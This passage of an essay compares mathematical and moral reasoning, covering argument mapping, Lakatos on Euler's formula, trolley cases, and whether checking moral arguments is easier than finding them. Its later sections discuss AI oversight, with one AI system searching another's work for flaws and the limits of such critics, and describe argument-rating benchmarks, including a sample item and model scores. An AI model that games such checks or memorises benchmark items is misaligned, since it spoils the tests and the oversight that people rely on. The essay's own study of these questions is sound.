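There is some evidence that mapping arguments makes people better at following them. Cullen and colleagues taught it to 105 first-year students at Princeton in a 12-week seminar, using papers by professional philosophers and about five and a half hours of problem sets a week. Before and after the seminar, the students took logical reasoning tests from the entrance exam for American law schools. Their scores rose by 2.6 questions, while those of 56 students who hadn't taken the seminar rose by about half a question, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave higher marks to essays from one seminar group than to essays from students in a lecture course.

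For comparison, Clearing House Unterricht (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching that found an average effect of 0.30. But Cullen and colleagues did not assign their seminar students at random. The students also had small classes and a great deal of feedback, and nobody taught the comparison group to analyse arguments without diagrams. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

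*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* reports another trial, in which 81 psychology students either spent eight weeks learning to map arguments, spent them learning to outline arguments as indented lists, or received neither training. Compared with the untrained group, students who learned mapping did better on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and those who learned outlining did better on analysis and inductive reasoning. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from practice in breaking arguments into their parts, whether as maps or outlines.

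These tests also have answer keys. A law school entrance question might ask which statement an argument assumes, and every competent examiner will give the same answer. Better scores suggest that people who learn mapping get better at checking what follows from what, but don't show that they get better at judging whether the levelling premise is true.

### The missing base theory

The premises of the Mere Addition argument imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't imply the premises. Someone could accept the conclusion on religious authority and still reject the addition premise. By contrast, a mathematician who accepts RCA₀ and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem has to accept arithmetical comprehension, whatever their reason for believing the theorem.

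To get more equivalences in ethics, philosophers would need a base theory that all sides accept and that leaves the disputed premises open. A complete moral theory would be too strong. Total utilitarianism, for example, settles every comparison of populations, so any two true comparisons are trivially equivalent relative to it. Transitivity seems more suitable because it is abstract and most people take it for granted, but it is among the premises disputed in the Mere Addition argument. It is safer to assume that a population is better if everyone in it is better off, but very little follows from that alone.

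Mathematicians don't all agree either. RCA₀ uses classical logic, which constructivists reject. But they can study equivalences in constructive logic instead, and much of the work carries over. Voting theorists can do something similar because they can specify exactly what a ballot contains. Singer and his critics dispute even the framework of his argument about giving, because they disagree about whether a person's own projects should count for more than other people's when deciding what to do.

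Philosophers can often establish that certain judgements are inconsistent and which of them each theory gives up. This is useful even to people who never change their minds, because it stops them from claiming to have avoided a problem when they have only exchanged it for another. Huemer and Temkin could agree on every line of the table of responses, and Huemer would still accept the conclusion about the enormous population while Temkin would still give up transitivity.

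## What if the concepts change while the argument is being tested?

Huemer and Temkin can agree on a table of responses only if they mean the same thing by "better than". People who test an argument do not always start with that much agreement, and sometimes they find out what they mean by a word only when somebody produces a case they had never thought of. This happens in both mathematics and ethics. The best-known study of it is Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), in which a teacher and his pupils argue about a formula for solids, while the footnotes report which mathematicians really held the pupils' views.

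### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if V is the number of its corners, E the number of its edges and F the number of its faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5, which is also 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811. Here it is, with the figures for a cube in brackets:

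1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. We have lost one face and nothing else, so we need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. (8 − 12 + 5 = 1)
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. (8 − 17 + 10 = 1)
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a corner. The total again stays the same.
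4. A single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So the total was 1 all along, and it was 2 for the polyhedron.

One of the pupils soon finds a fault in the third step. If we take a triangle out of the middle of the network, like a piece from a jigsaw puzzle, we remove a face but no edges or corners. The teacher therefore specifies triangles on the boundary. The pupil then removes eight boundary triangles in an order that leaves two separate ones, for which the total is 2. So the triangles have to come off in a suitable order, and the proof has to show that there is one. (For a network of this kind, there always is.)

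None of this counted against Euler's formula, which is true of the cube even if the proof is flawed. Lakatos calls such cases local counterexamples because they refute a step in the proof, whereas a global counterexample refutes the theorem itself.

### The hollow cube and the picture frame

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published two global counterexamples in 1812–13. The first is a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside. The hollow has as many corners, edges and faces as the outside, so the count is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had opaque ones inside them.

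The other is a picture frame made of four bars with slanting joints at the corners. Each joint has 4 corner points and 4 edges running between them, and each bar has 4 long edges and 4 faces, so corner points minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Without the joints, the front and the back would each be a single ring-shaped face, and the count would be 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Whether the frame is a counterexample therefore depends partly on what we call a face.

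### Monsters, exceptions and guilty steps

A pupil called Gamma wants to give up the formula, but Delta, who admires it, rejects the counterexamples instead. He says that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. He adds that a pregnant woman doesn't refute the claim that people have one head. Another pupil, Alpha, then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge to make one surface, with a count of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that in a real polyhedron, exactly two polygons meet at every edge.

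To exclude the picture frame, he requires that every point in space lie on at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. If the point is in the frame's opening, every plane through it cuts the frame in two separate polygons. Ernest de Jonquières seriously proposed this requirement in 1890. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented solids that satisfy Euler's formula.

Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. Alpha mocks it by proposing a perfect definition, under which a polyhedron is any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample could then arise, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of the theorem, but nobody would learn anything about solids from that proof.

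Exception-barring is more cautious. It keeps the definition and restricts the theorem to a safe class of solids, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or openings. But an L-shaped block is not convex, and its count is 12 − 18 + 8 = 2, so this restriction excludes cases where the formula is true. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with the frame.

The last method is to find the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample, which here is the first step. If we cut a face out of the hollow cube, one of its two surfaces remains closed and can't be flattened without tearing. A frame with one face missing won't lie flat either, because its surface still runs all the way round the opening. We then make the step a condition of the theorem: if a polyhedron can be stretched flat after losing a face, then V − E + F = 2. The frame is no longer a counterexample because it doesn't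 meet the condition. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes how the same method deals with unstated assumptions in a proof.

Delta's definitions and this condition both exclude the frame, but the condition comes from the proof, and we can test whether a solid meets it without counting anything. It also identifies a class of solids worth studying for other reasons, those whose surface we could inflate into a sphere. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) counts this as a real discovery. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) explain in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* that Cauchy's proof ignores lengths and areas and uses only properties that survive stretching. Mathematicians began with solids and ended up studying surfaces, a subject now called topology.

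### The general formula

Once we know that hollows and tunnels change the count, we can work out by how much. A hollow adds 2, because it creates a second closed surface with its own count of 2. To bore a tunnel through a solid, we remove two faces with n sides each, one at either end, and join their corners with n new edges. These edges border n new faces, which line the tunnel. The new edges and faces cancel out in the count, so removing the two end faces lowers it by 2.

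If S is the number of separate surfaces and T the number of tunnels, this gives V − E + F = 2S − 2T. The hollow cube has two surfaces and no tunnels, so its total is 4. The frame has one of each, so its total is 0. The formula assumes that no face has a hole in it and that the surfaces don't touch themselves or each other, which rules out Alpha's joined pyramids. A full proof also has to show that every remaining case can be built up in this way. Euler's formula is the special case with one surface and no tunnels. Currie describes this as a general recipe for finding what the counterexamples have that the original cases lack and adding a quantity for it to the formula.

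There is no obvious point at which to stop extending a concept. A cylinder has 3 faces, 2 circular edges and no corners, so corners minus edges plus faces is 1, and one of the pupils insists that it is a polyhedron too. Currie points out that, with enough effort, we could define "corner" and "edge" for continuous functions and start counting those. He doubts that there is a general test for which extensions are worthwhile. His best suggestion is that good ones lead to interesting new conjectures, but he admits that this is hardly satisfactory.

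An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through, as with the two senses of "needless". Here the meaning changes between one version of an argument and the next. Later in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi even says that the frame never contradicted Euler's formula as people first understood it, because they weren't talking about frames. According to Pi, the frame became a counterexample only when somebody stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover it.

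### How much of mathematics grows like this?

The logician Solomon Feferman, one of the sceptics about projective determinacy, thought that the method shows up more clearly in another of Lakatos's examples. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, tells the story. In 1821 Cauchy claimed to prove that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a function, then that function is continuous too, meaning roughly that its graph has no jumps. But the sum

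sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

has a graph of sloping lines with jumps between them, and mathematicians had known this since 1807. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out the conflict in 1826 and retreated to a safe class of functions, those that are sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on.

In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof. The proof requires that the same number of terms bring the sum within a given distance of its limit for every x. In the series above, the closer x is to a jump, the more terms it takes. Seidel's condition, now called uniform convergence, is a standard part of analysis.

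Feferman was impressed by such cases but thought that Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument". Lakatos dated the method to 1847, so the two thousand years of mathematics before then need another explanation. All his examples are claims that everything of one kind has a certain property, but mathematicians also prove that particular things exist, such as a ruler-and-compass construction of a regular polygon with 17 sides. They developed group theory and linear algebra to organise what they already knew, not because counterexamples forced them to. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* similarly argues that changes in concepts are often rational but are not usually driven by proofs and refutations.

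Feferman also thought that some concepts don't need refining. His example is the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, which he called "crystal-clear". He noted that criticism of proofs in number theory had never turned into criticism of the idea of a number.

The history of number theory gives Lakatos a partial defence. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used an enlarged number system. He assumed that numbers in this system break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville questioned this step, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that it fails in general. It also fails in a simpler system that counts √−5 as a whole number, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Kummer had restored unique factorisation by introducing "ideal" numbers, which he used to prove Fermat's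 theorem for many exponents. The theorem is about ordinary whole numbers, whose meaning never changed, but mathematicians had to rethink what a prime is in order to prove it.

This doesn't answer the point about group theory, and Lakatos's account describes young, unsettled subjects more convincingly than it describes mathematics as a whole. Feferman's last criticism was that Lakatos said nothing distinctive about mathematics, since his "proofs" could be any more or less convincing arguments. That generality helps a comparison with ethics, because moral philosophers have many such arguments and spend much of their time looking for counterexamples to them.

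### Double effect and the trolley

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act that causes harm as a side effect if the agent foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, and if the good the act does is great enough to justify the harm. It forbids harming people as a means to the same good. Under this doctrine, a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that children next door will die, but he may not bomb the children to demoralise the enemy.

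In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot tested the doctrine of double effect on the driver of a runaway tram. Five men are working on the track ahead, and the driver can only steer onto another track, where one man is working. The doctrine explains why he may steer, because the one man's death does nothing to save the five. But Foot also described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but only by releasing deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect too, yet it seems wrong to make the gas.

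Foot suggested a different principle, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The hospital would kill one person to help five.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he fails to save the five but kills nobody. Foot's principle therefore forbids him to turn the tram, but most people think he may. They also think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram, though this too would kill one person to save five.

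In 1985 Thomson added a piece of track to the bystander's case, so that the side track loops round and rejoins the main one behind the five. If the side track were empty, the trolley would kill the five from the other direction, but the man on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. The bystander's plan now works only because the trolley hits the man, so the bystander seems to be using him as a means. Thomson could not believe that a few extra metres of track make so much moral difference.

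| Case | Double effect | Foot's principle | Common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers towards one man | Permits | Permits | Permissible |
| Hospital makes the gas | Permits | Forbids | Wrong |
| Bystander throws the switch | Permits | Forbids | Permissible |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | Forbids | Forbids | Wrong |
| Bystander throws the switch, with loop | Seems to forbid | Forbids | Divided |

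### Ad hoc exclusion or improvement?

A defender of double effect could use monster-barring by saying that we "intend" a harm only when it would be wrong to cause it. No case could then refute the doctrine, but it would be empty, like Alpha's perfect definition, because we would have to know whether an act was wrong before we could apply the doctrine.

Foot's change was much better than that. She supported it with a judgment unrelated to trams or hospitals, that letting strangers abroad starve is less bad than sending them poisoned food. Her principle fits both this judgment and the gas case, which had caused trouble for double effect. It was a real improvement, even though the bystander case later raised a problem for it.

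Thomson's own proposal in 1985 was, roughly, that we may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, as long as we don't seriously violate anyone's rights. This is closer to exception-barring, because it marks out cases in which killing one person to save five seems acceptable. It also covers cases without trolleys, such as deflecting a missile from a large city to a small one. But it does little to explain why redirecting a threat should be so much better than creating one.

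Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, looked for a faulty step in the refutation. The loop case counts against double effect only if we assume that anyone who acts because a certain effect will occur must intend that effect. Kamm rejects that assumption. Suppose I want to give a party but don't want to clean up alone afterwards. I expect my guests to feel indebted and help. I give the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

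Kamm thinks the same is true of the loop. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new threat from behind, but the man's body will block it. The bystander acts because the man will be hit, and would have no reason to turn the trolley if he weren't, but he need not aim at hitting the man. Kamm called the revised principle the doctrine of triple effect. It forbids us to intend a harm but allows us to act because we expect one.

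The party example counts in Kamm's favour, since we can accept the distinction without having any view about trolleys, just as we can test whether a surface will lie flat without counting its corners. Her description of the loop case is more doubtful. She treats the same trolley as two successive threats, but if the loop were only a metre long, it would be hard to believe that the bystander had dealt with one threat and then met another. A critic may suspect that she divides the danger in two because this gives the answer she wants.

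Lakatos later proposed a test for revisions of this kind in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that a series of theories is progressive if each new one predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the event. Alasdair MacIntyre, who drew on Lakatos in a 1977 article and later wrote about rival moral traditions, argued that a better theory should also explain why people found the old one credible and where it went wrong.

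The formula that accounts for tunnels passes MacIntyre's test easily, because Euler had checked only solids without tunnels. Kamm's doctrine does fairly well too. People who act because a harm will occur usually also act in order to cause it, and in those cases her doctrine gives the same verdict as the old one.

Kamm's doctrine also makes something like a new prediction. Suppose the enemy would rebuild a bombed munitions factory at once, but will be too grief-stricken to do so because the bombing will also kill children next door. A pilot who knows this bombs the factory only because the children will die, since bombing it would otherwise be pointless, but he doesn't bomb it in order to kill them. Kamm's doctrine can permit this. Lakatos's test requires a prediction to be unexpected, as this one is, and also to turn out true. Astronomers could test Newton's theory by waiting to see whether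 Halley's comet returned as predicted. In the bombing case, readers who find the pilot's act acceptable will count it in favour of Kamm's doctrine, while those who find it no better than terror bombing will count it as a refutation.

### Proving the theorem again

Once Euler's theorem includes the condition about stretching, anyone can recheck Cauchy's four steps, and the first step now covers every solid the theorem is about. The new proof doesn't depend on who was right about the word "polyhedron". Delta can refuse to call the frame a polyhedron and still accept the general formula as true of frames. Kamm can derive the verdict on the loop from her doctrine, but she has no proof of the doctrine to repair. She can only compare the doctrine with judgements about further cases, which is the method of reflective equilibrium.

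Those judgements are less stable than counts of corners. In an online study that Marc Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, about 85 per cent of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley in a case like the bystander's, about 56 per cent thought it permissible in the loop case, and about 12 per cent thought it permissible to push the man off the footbridge. In 2012 Matthew Liao and colleagues found that people's answers about the loop depended on which other trolley case they had just read. Because the loop divides people almost evenly and their answers shift with the order of the questions, it is weak evidence for or against double effect.

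People largely agree that the bystander may turn the trolley, but even Thomson, the most prominent supporter of that view, changed her mind in 2008. She imagined that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five, and if he isn't willing to, she thought, he may not make another man do it. If she was right, the bystander was never a counterexample to Foot's principle, and nobody needed to revise the principle because of him. By contrast, mathematicians argued for most of the nineteenth century about whether the hollow cube is a polyhedron, but they all agreed that its vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 4.

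## Is judging a moral argument still easier than finding one?

Judith Jarvis Thomson had been writing about the bystander for more than twenty years when she asked whether he could turn the trolley onto himself. Anyone who hears the suggestion can see that it matters, even if they disagree about what follows from it. Recognising the idea's importance was much easier than coming up with it, as we would expect if there were a generator–verifier gap (the amount by which checking an answer is easier than producing one). But one example doesn't show that ethics has such a gap in general. Moral argument involves reaching conclusions, finding arguments for them, checking whether the arguments are valid, judging the premises and noticing what an argument leaves out, and the gap may be different for each.

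### Conclusions, arguments and omissions

A bare conclusion such as "Eating meat is wrong" takes a second to write, and so does its denial. With only two possible answers, anyone who could reliably judge them could also reliably find the right one. A question such as how much of our income to give away has more possible answers, but "12 per cent" on its own gives a reader hardly anything to check. In mathematics, too, a conclusion can be easy to state and hard to check. Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

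Judging a moral argument is easier than finding one once someone has to supply reasons. Timmerman published the story of Lisa and the drowning children 43 years after the Singer article it criticises, yet a reader can see within a few minutes why it is a problem for line 2, the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The story was easier to find than the 43 years suggest, because nobody spent them searching and other philosophers had already written about repeated rescues. Still, few of Singer's readers would have thought of it themselves.

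Checking that an argument is valid can still be easier than finding the argument. No one noticed the contradiction in Gödel's axioms about God for more than forty years, but anyone can confirm it in five lines. Most moral arguments are so short that writing a valid one is also easy, but people still miss gaps, such as the one Luczak found in the best-known version of Singer's argument.

Omissions are the hardest case for the judge. Nothing left out of a sound argument can make its conclusion false, so an omission can do harm only by hiding a false premise. Suppose a council argues that it should build a dam if the benefits outweigh the harms, and that they do. To support the second premise, its experts weigh the electricity against the flooded homes. Their figures are all correct, but they leave out the people who fish downstream. A reader who checks every figure will find no error. She will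 catch the omission only if she thinks of the fishermen herself, which the experts failed to do.

### Does judging a premise take the finder's insight?

One could argue that all general moral premises are like the council's second premise. Line 2 covers every situation in which somebody could prevent something bad. Before accepting it, a reader needs some assurance that it never gives the wrong answer, and the obvious way to get that is to look for situations where it does, as Timmerman did. Readers will accept the principle unless they have the imagination to think of such a situation, in which case they could have found the objection without his help. On this view, judging a moral argument well is no easier than finding one, because it takes as much insight. Mathematicians accept general claims too, but they have proofs. The proof about even numbers covers infinitely many pairs, so its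 readers don't have to search for a pair that breaks the rule.

This is a good argument about what it takes to accept a premise with confidence, but it makes testing a premise sound harder than it is. A reader of line 2 has a definite statement and can check what it implies about cases she already has a view on, much as set theorists test an axiom by its consequences. Some of the search for counterexamples is routine. We can change who gains and who loses, make the numbers very large, or repeat a case many times, and Lisa's predicament is roughly the pond case repeated. The argument also assumes a single judge working alone. Once a principle is in print, thousands of people can test it, and only one of them has to think of a counterexample for the others to recognise it.

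The computer scientist Paul Christiano thinks judging is easier in nearly every field he knows. He says a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, even in areas nobody has yet formalised. He believes the same of philosophy papers, though he admits that such fields offer less objective evidence and that other people's intuitions differ.

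Computer scientists eventually find out whether an idea was important by seeing whether it leads to theorems and programs. When philosophers call a paper good, they usually mean that it is original and hard to answer. Many who are sure that Singer is wrong still assign his article to their students. Philosophers can recognise a good argument, but that doesn't mean they can recognise a true premise.

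John Wentworth, who like Christiano works on AI safety, thinks we can check for flaws but not for omissions. If he asks an AI system whether an analysis is missing any key ideas, he says he can usually verify the answer when it names one, but not when it says nothing is missing. He also suspects that everyday life makes checking look easier than it is, because we tend to give other people tasks whose results are easy to check.

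Christiano's answer is to have critics search for flaws. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, so we could have one AI system look for holes in another's work and check only what it reports. Wentworth replied that ordinary people can't always verify a flaw when someone points it out, since juries are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer explains what is wrong with the other side's case. As another participant in the discussion noted, the jury example is weak evidence because juries can go wrong for other reasons. A more serious problem is that a critic who reports nothing may have searched badly.

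In ethics, even a reported flaw can be hard to confirm. We can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but Lisa's case refutes line 2 only for readers who agree that she may sometimes go to the theatre. Every reader can confirm that accepting line 2 conflicts with allowing her the evening. So invalid steps, false statements of fact and conflicts between judgements do seem much easier to confirm than to discover in ethics. It would be misleading to say the same of the choice between line 2 and Lisa's evening, because the person who thought of the case is no better placed to make that choice than someone who reads about it.

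### Philosophy without feedback

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, has asked how people could check philosophical work done by AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they check whether a number went up. In mathematics and the natural sciences they use proofs and experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record of consensus and progress there much weaker.

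Ethics may be harder to evaluate than the rest of this group. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people who predict the distant future can practise on shorter-term predictions and see how they turn out. Moral philosophers never get this kind of feedback. They can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but agreement doesn't show that the opinion is right. He also suspects that some moral questions, such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments, have no single correct answer. If so, a good judge would extend our moral concepts in a way that we would endorse on reflection, and different people might endorse different ways.

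Carlsmith wants AI developers to have the best human philosophers evaluate reasoning that they could not have produced themselves. He assumes that judging a philosophical argument is easier than finding one. Christiano's examples from physics show why this assumption needs an argument. It is much easier to verify that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to invent quantum mechanics, but that is because physicists agree on the phenomena. A moral theory has only our judgements to explain, and people disagree about some of those.

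Many people still feel that we would recognize the right moral principle if somebody showed it to us. *Ethics* (2025), a book chapter on moral realism, examines a similar feeling. Nobody finds it paradoxical that we might never know the truth about the continuum hypothesis, but many people find it strange that we might never know the true moral principles. This difference is relatively easy to explain if moral truth depends on our own attitudes. Moral realists, who think it doesn't, have to explain either why moral facts should be easier to know than mathematical ones or why so many people believe they are.

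### How doubt builds up

A judge who is good at assessing single premises may still be unsure whether a long argument is sound. Suppose an argument needs five premises, and the judge is 90 per cent sure of each. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Number of premises | All true, at 0.9 each | All true, at 0.99 each |
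|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

To be 90 per cent sure of all five, the reader would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each, and few people are that sure of a disputed moral claim.

Real premises are seldom independent. If all five depend on the same view about what makes a life go well, they may be all true or all false together, and the probability that they are all true could be as high as 0.9. If no two of them can be false at once, that probability drops to 0.5, because each has a 0.1 chance of being false and these chances add up. These figures apply to the premises and not to the conclusion, which may be true for some other reason. Spelling an argument out in more lines exposes doubts that a shorter version hid, rather than creating new ones.

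The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a proof. A referee who is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only about 37 per cent sure that they are all correct. Mathematicians can make every step practically certain by having the proof checked by a kernel, the small program at the core of a proof assistant, but no program can do the same for moral premises. The person who found a moral argument has the same doubts about its premises as its readers, so judging the argument is still easier than finding it, but the doubts limit how much anyone can learn by checking.

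### Six people rate 52 critiques

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected texts that defend positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields without an answer key, along with critiques of those texts. They believe that arguments in these fields are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially if the rater can see what an argument is replying to. For example, we may not know whether utilitarianism is true, but we can tell that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is irrelevant if the utilitarian has already assumed that all amounts are finite.

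One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the objection fails, though it sounds right. The three people who rated this critique gave it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, an AI system from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. A better critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1.

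To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate 52 critiques of 19 positions, while a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how important the claims it attacks are to the position, how far it refutes them and how good it is overall. They first worked without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. The table shows how far the ratings were, on average, from the average of everyone's final ratings.

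| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| The raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| The raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, first attempt | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after rechecking but before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, the best AI system they tested | 0.169 |

Cooper removed more than a third of the difference before hearing from the other raters. She could see ratings by AI systems while she rechecked, but thought they helped little. Some apparent disagreement about an argument may come from reading it too quickly.

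When the raters initially disagreed by a lot, the most common causes were that they had interpreted the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Some disputes were more substantive, for example about whether a line of argument was basically correct. Discussion resolved nearly all the large disagreements, but three remained:

- In one case, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
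- Another concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The raters differed on how compelling this is, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
- The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, if necessary by relocating households. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

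In the most encouraging result, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it, so people can sometimes judge an argument separately from its conclusion. But this was one critique, and four of the small group of raters were creating the dataset together. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions. Raters can also agree and all be wrong, as six ancient Greek slave owners might have been about a critique of slavery.

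The test also didn't compare judging a critique with finding one. Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, but nobody measured how long it takes to write a critique that deserves a high score.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and AI developers can use it to measure how well their systems judge arguments. It is the largest part of an index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published on 12 August 2026. The index combines three tests:

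| Test | Weight | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate arguments as the human raters did |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Give consistent answers, for example by never rating "A and B" as more probable than A |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies or accurate predictions of the decision-maker |

A score of 0 means random guessing, and 100 means the highest possible score on every test. Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would get only about 85 on the first test and, with perfect scores on the other two, about 91 overall (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). The best system in August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Systems were already close to the limit on the decision-theory questions. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right,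 while guessing would get 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

A high score on the argument test means that a system rates arguments much as Emery Cooper does, since she rated all but 16 of them. Her judgment may be worth imitating, but it could be wrong. The consistency test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a system could pass it with consistently bad moral views. The index also doesn't measure the gap between judging arguments and finding them, because it tests only judging. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing finding, which they hope to add later. One system writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing how people rated earlier arguments against the same position.

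### Belief bias

Cooper's group had a detailed rubric and hours of discussion. People without such help often let their opinion of a conclusion affect their judgement of the argument, even when they only have to say whether it is valid. Psychologists call this belief bias. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published a set of experiments in which students judged short arguments such as this one:

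1. No addictive things are inexpensive. (Premise)
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. (Premise)
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (Conclusion)

The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive, but it doesn't follow. The premises would also be true in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigars that counted as cigarettes, and where some other cigarettes were cheap and harmless. What does follow is that some cigarettes are not addictive. Across the experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments:

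| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Participants accepted most of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed, and rejected almost half of the valid ones whose conclusions they didn't. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 when it was believable. One explanation is that people look harder for a mistake when they dislike an argument's conclusion. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued instead that a believable conclusion makes people readier to say "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

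On either explanation, a reader's approval is poor evidence that an argument for a welcome conclusion is valid. A reader who would rather keep her money may see faults in Singer's argument that aren't there and miss real ones in a reply to it. We can avoid this bias when checking validity by replacing the words with letters or giving a formal version to a proof assistant. These methods don't help with judging a premise, because the reader has to consider its content.

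### Rewarding AI systems for good arguments

If people can recognise good moral arguments, training an AI system to produce them might also improve its verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a small language model. They used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program confirmed that in each dilemma, as formalised, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. It could not determine which duty should take priority.

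The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma from the standpoint of a given moral theory, compared them in pairs, and was trained to write more like the ones it chose. The researchers also compared its choices with people's ratings on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, showing it each pair in both orders. When it chose the same argument both times, people had also rated that argument higher in 78.5 per cent of cases.

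| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

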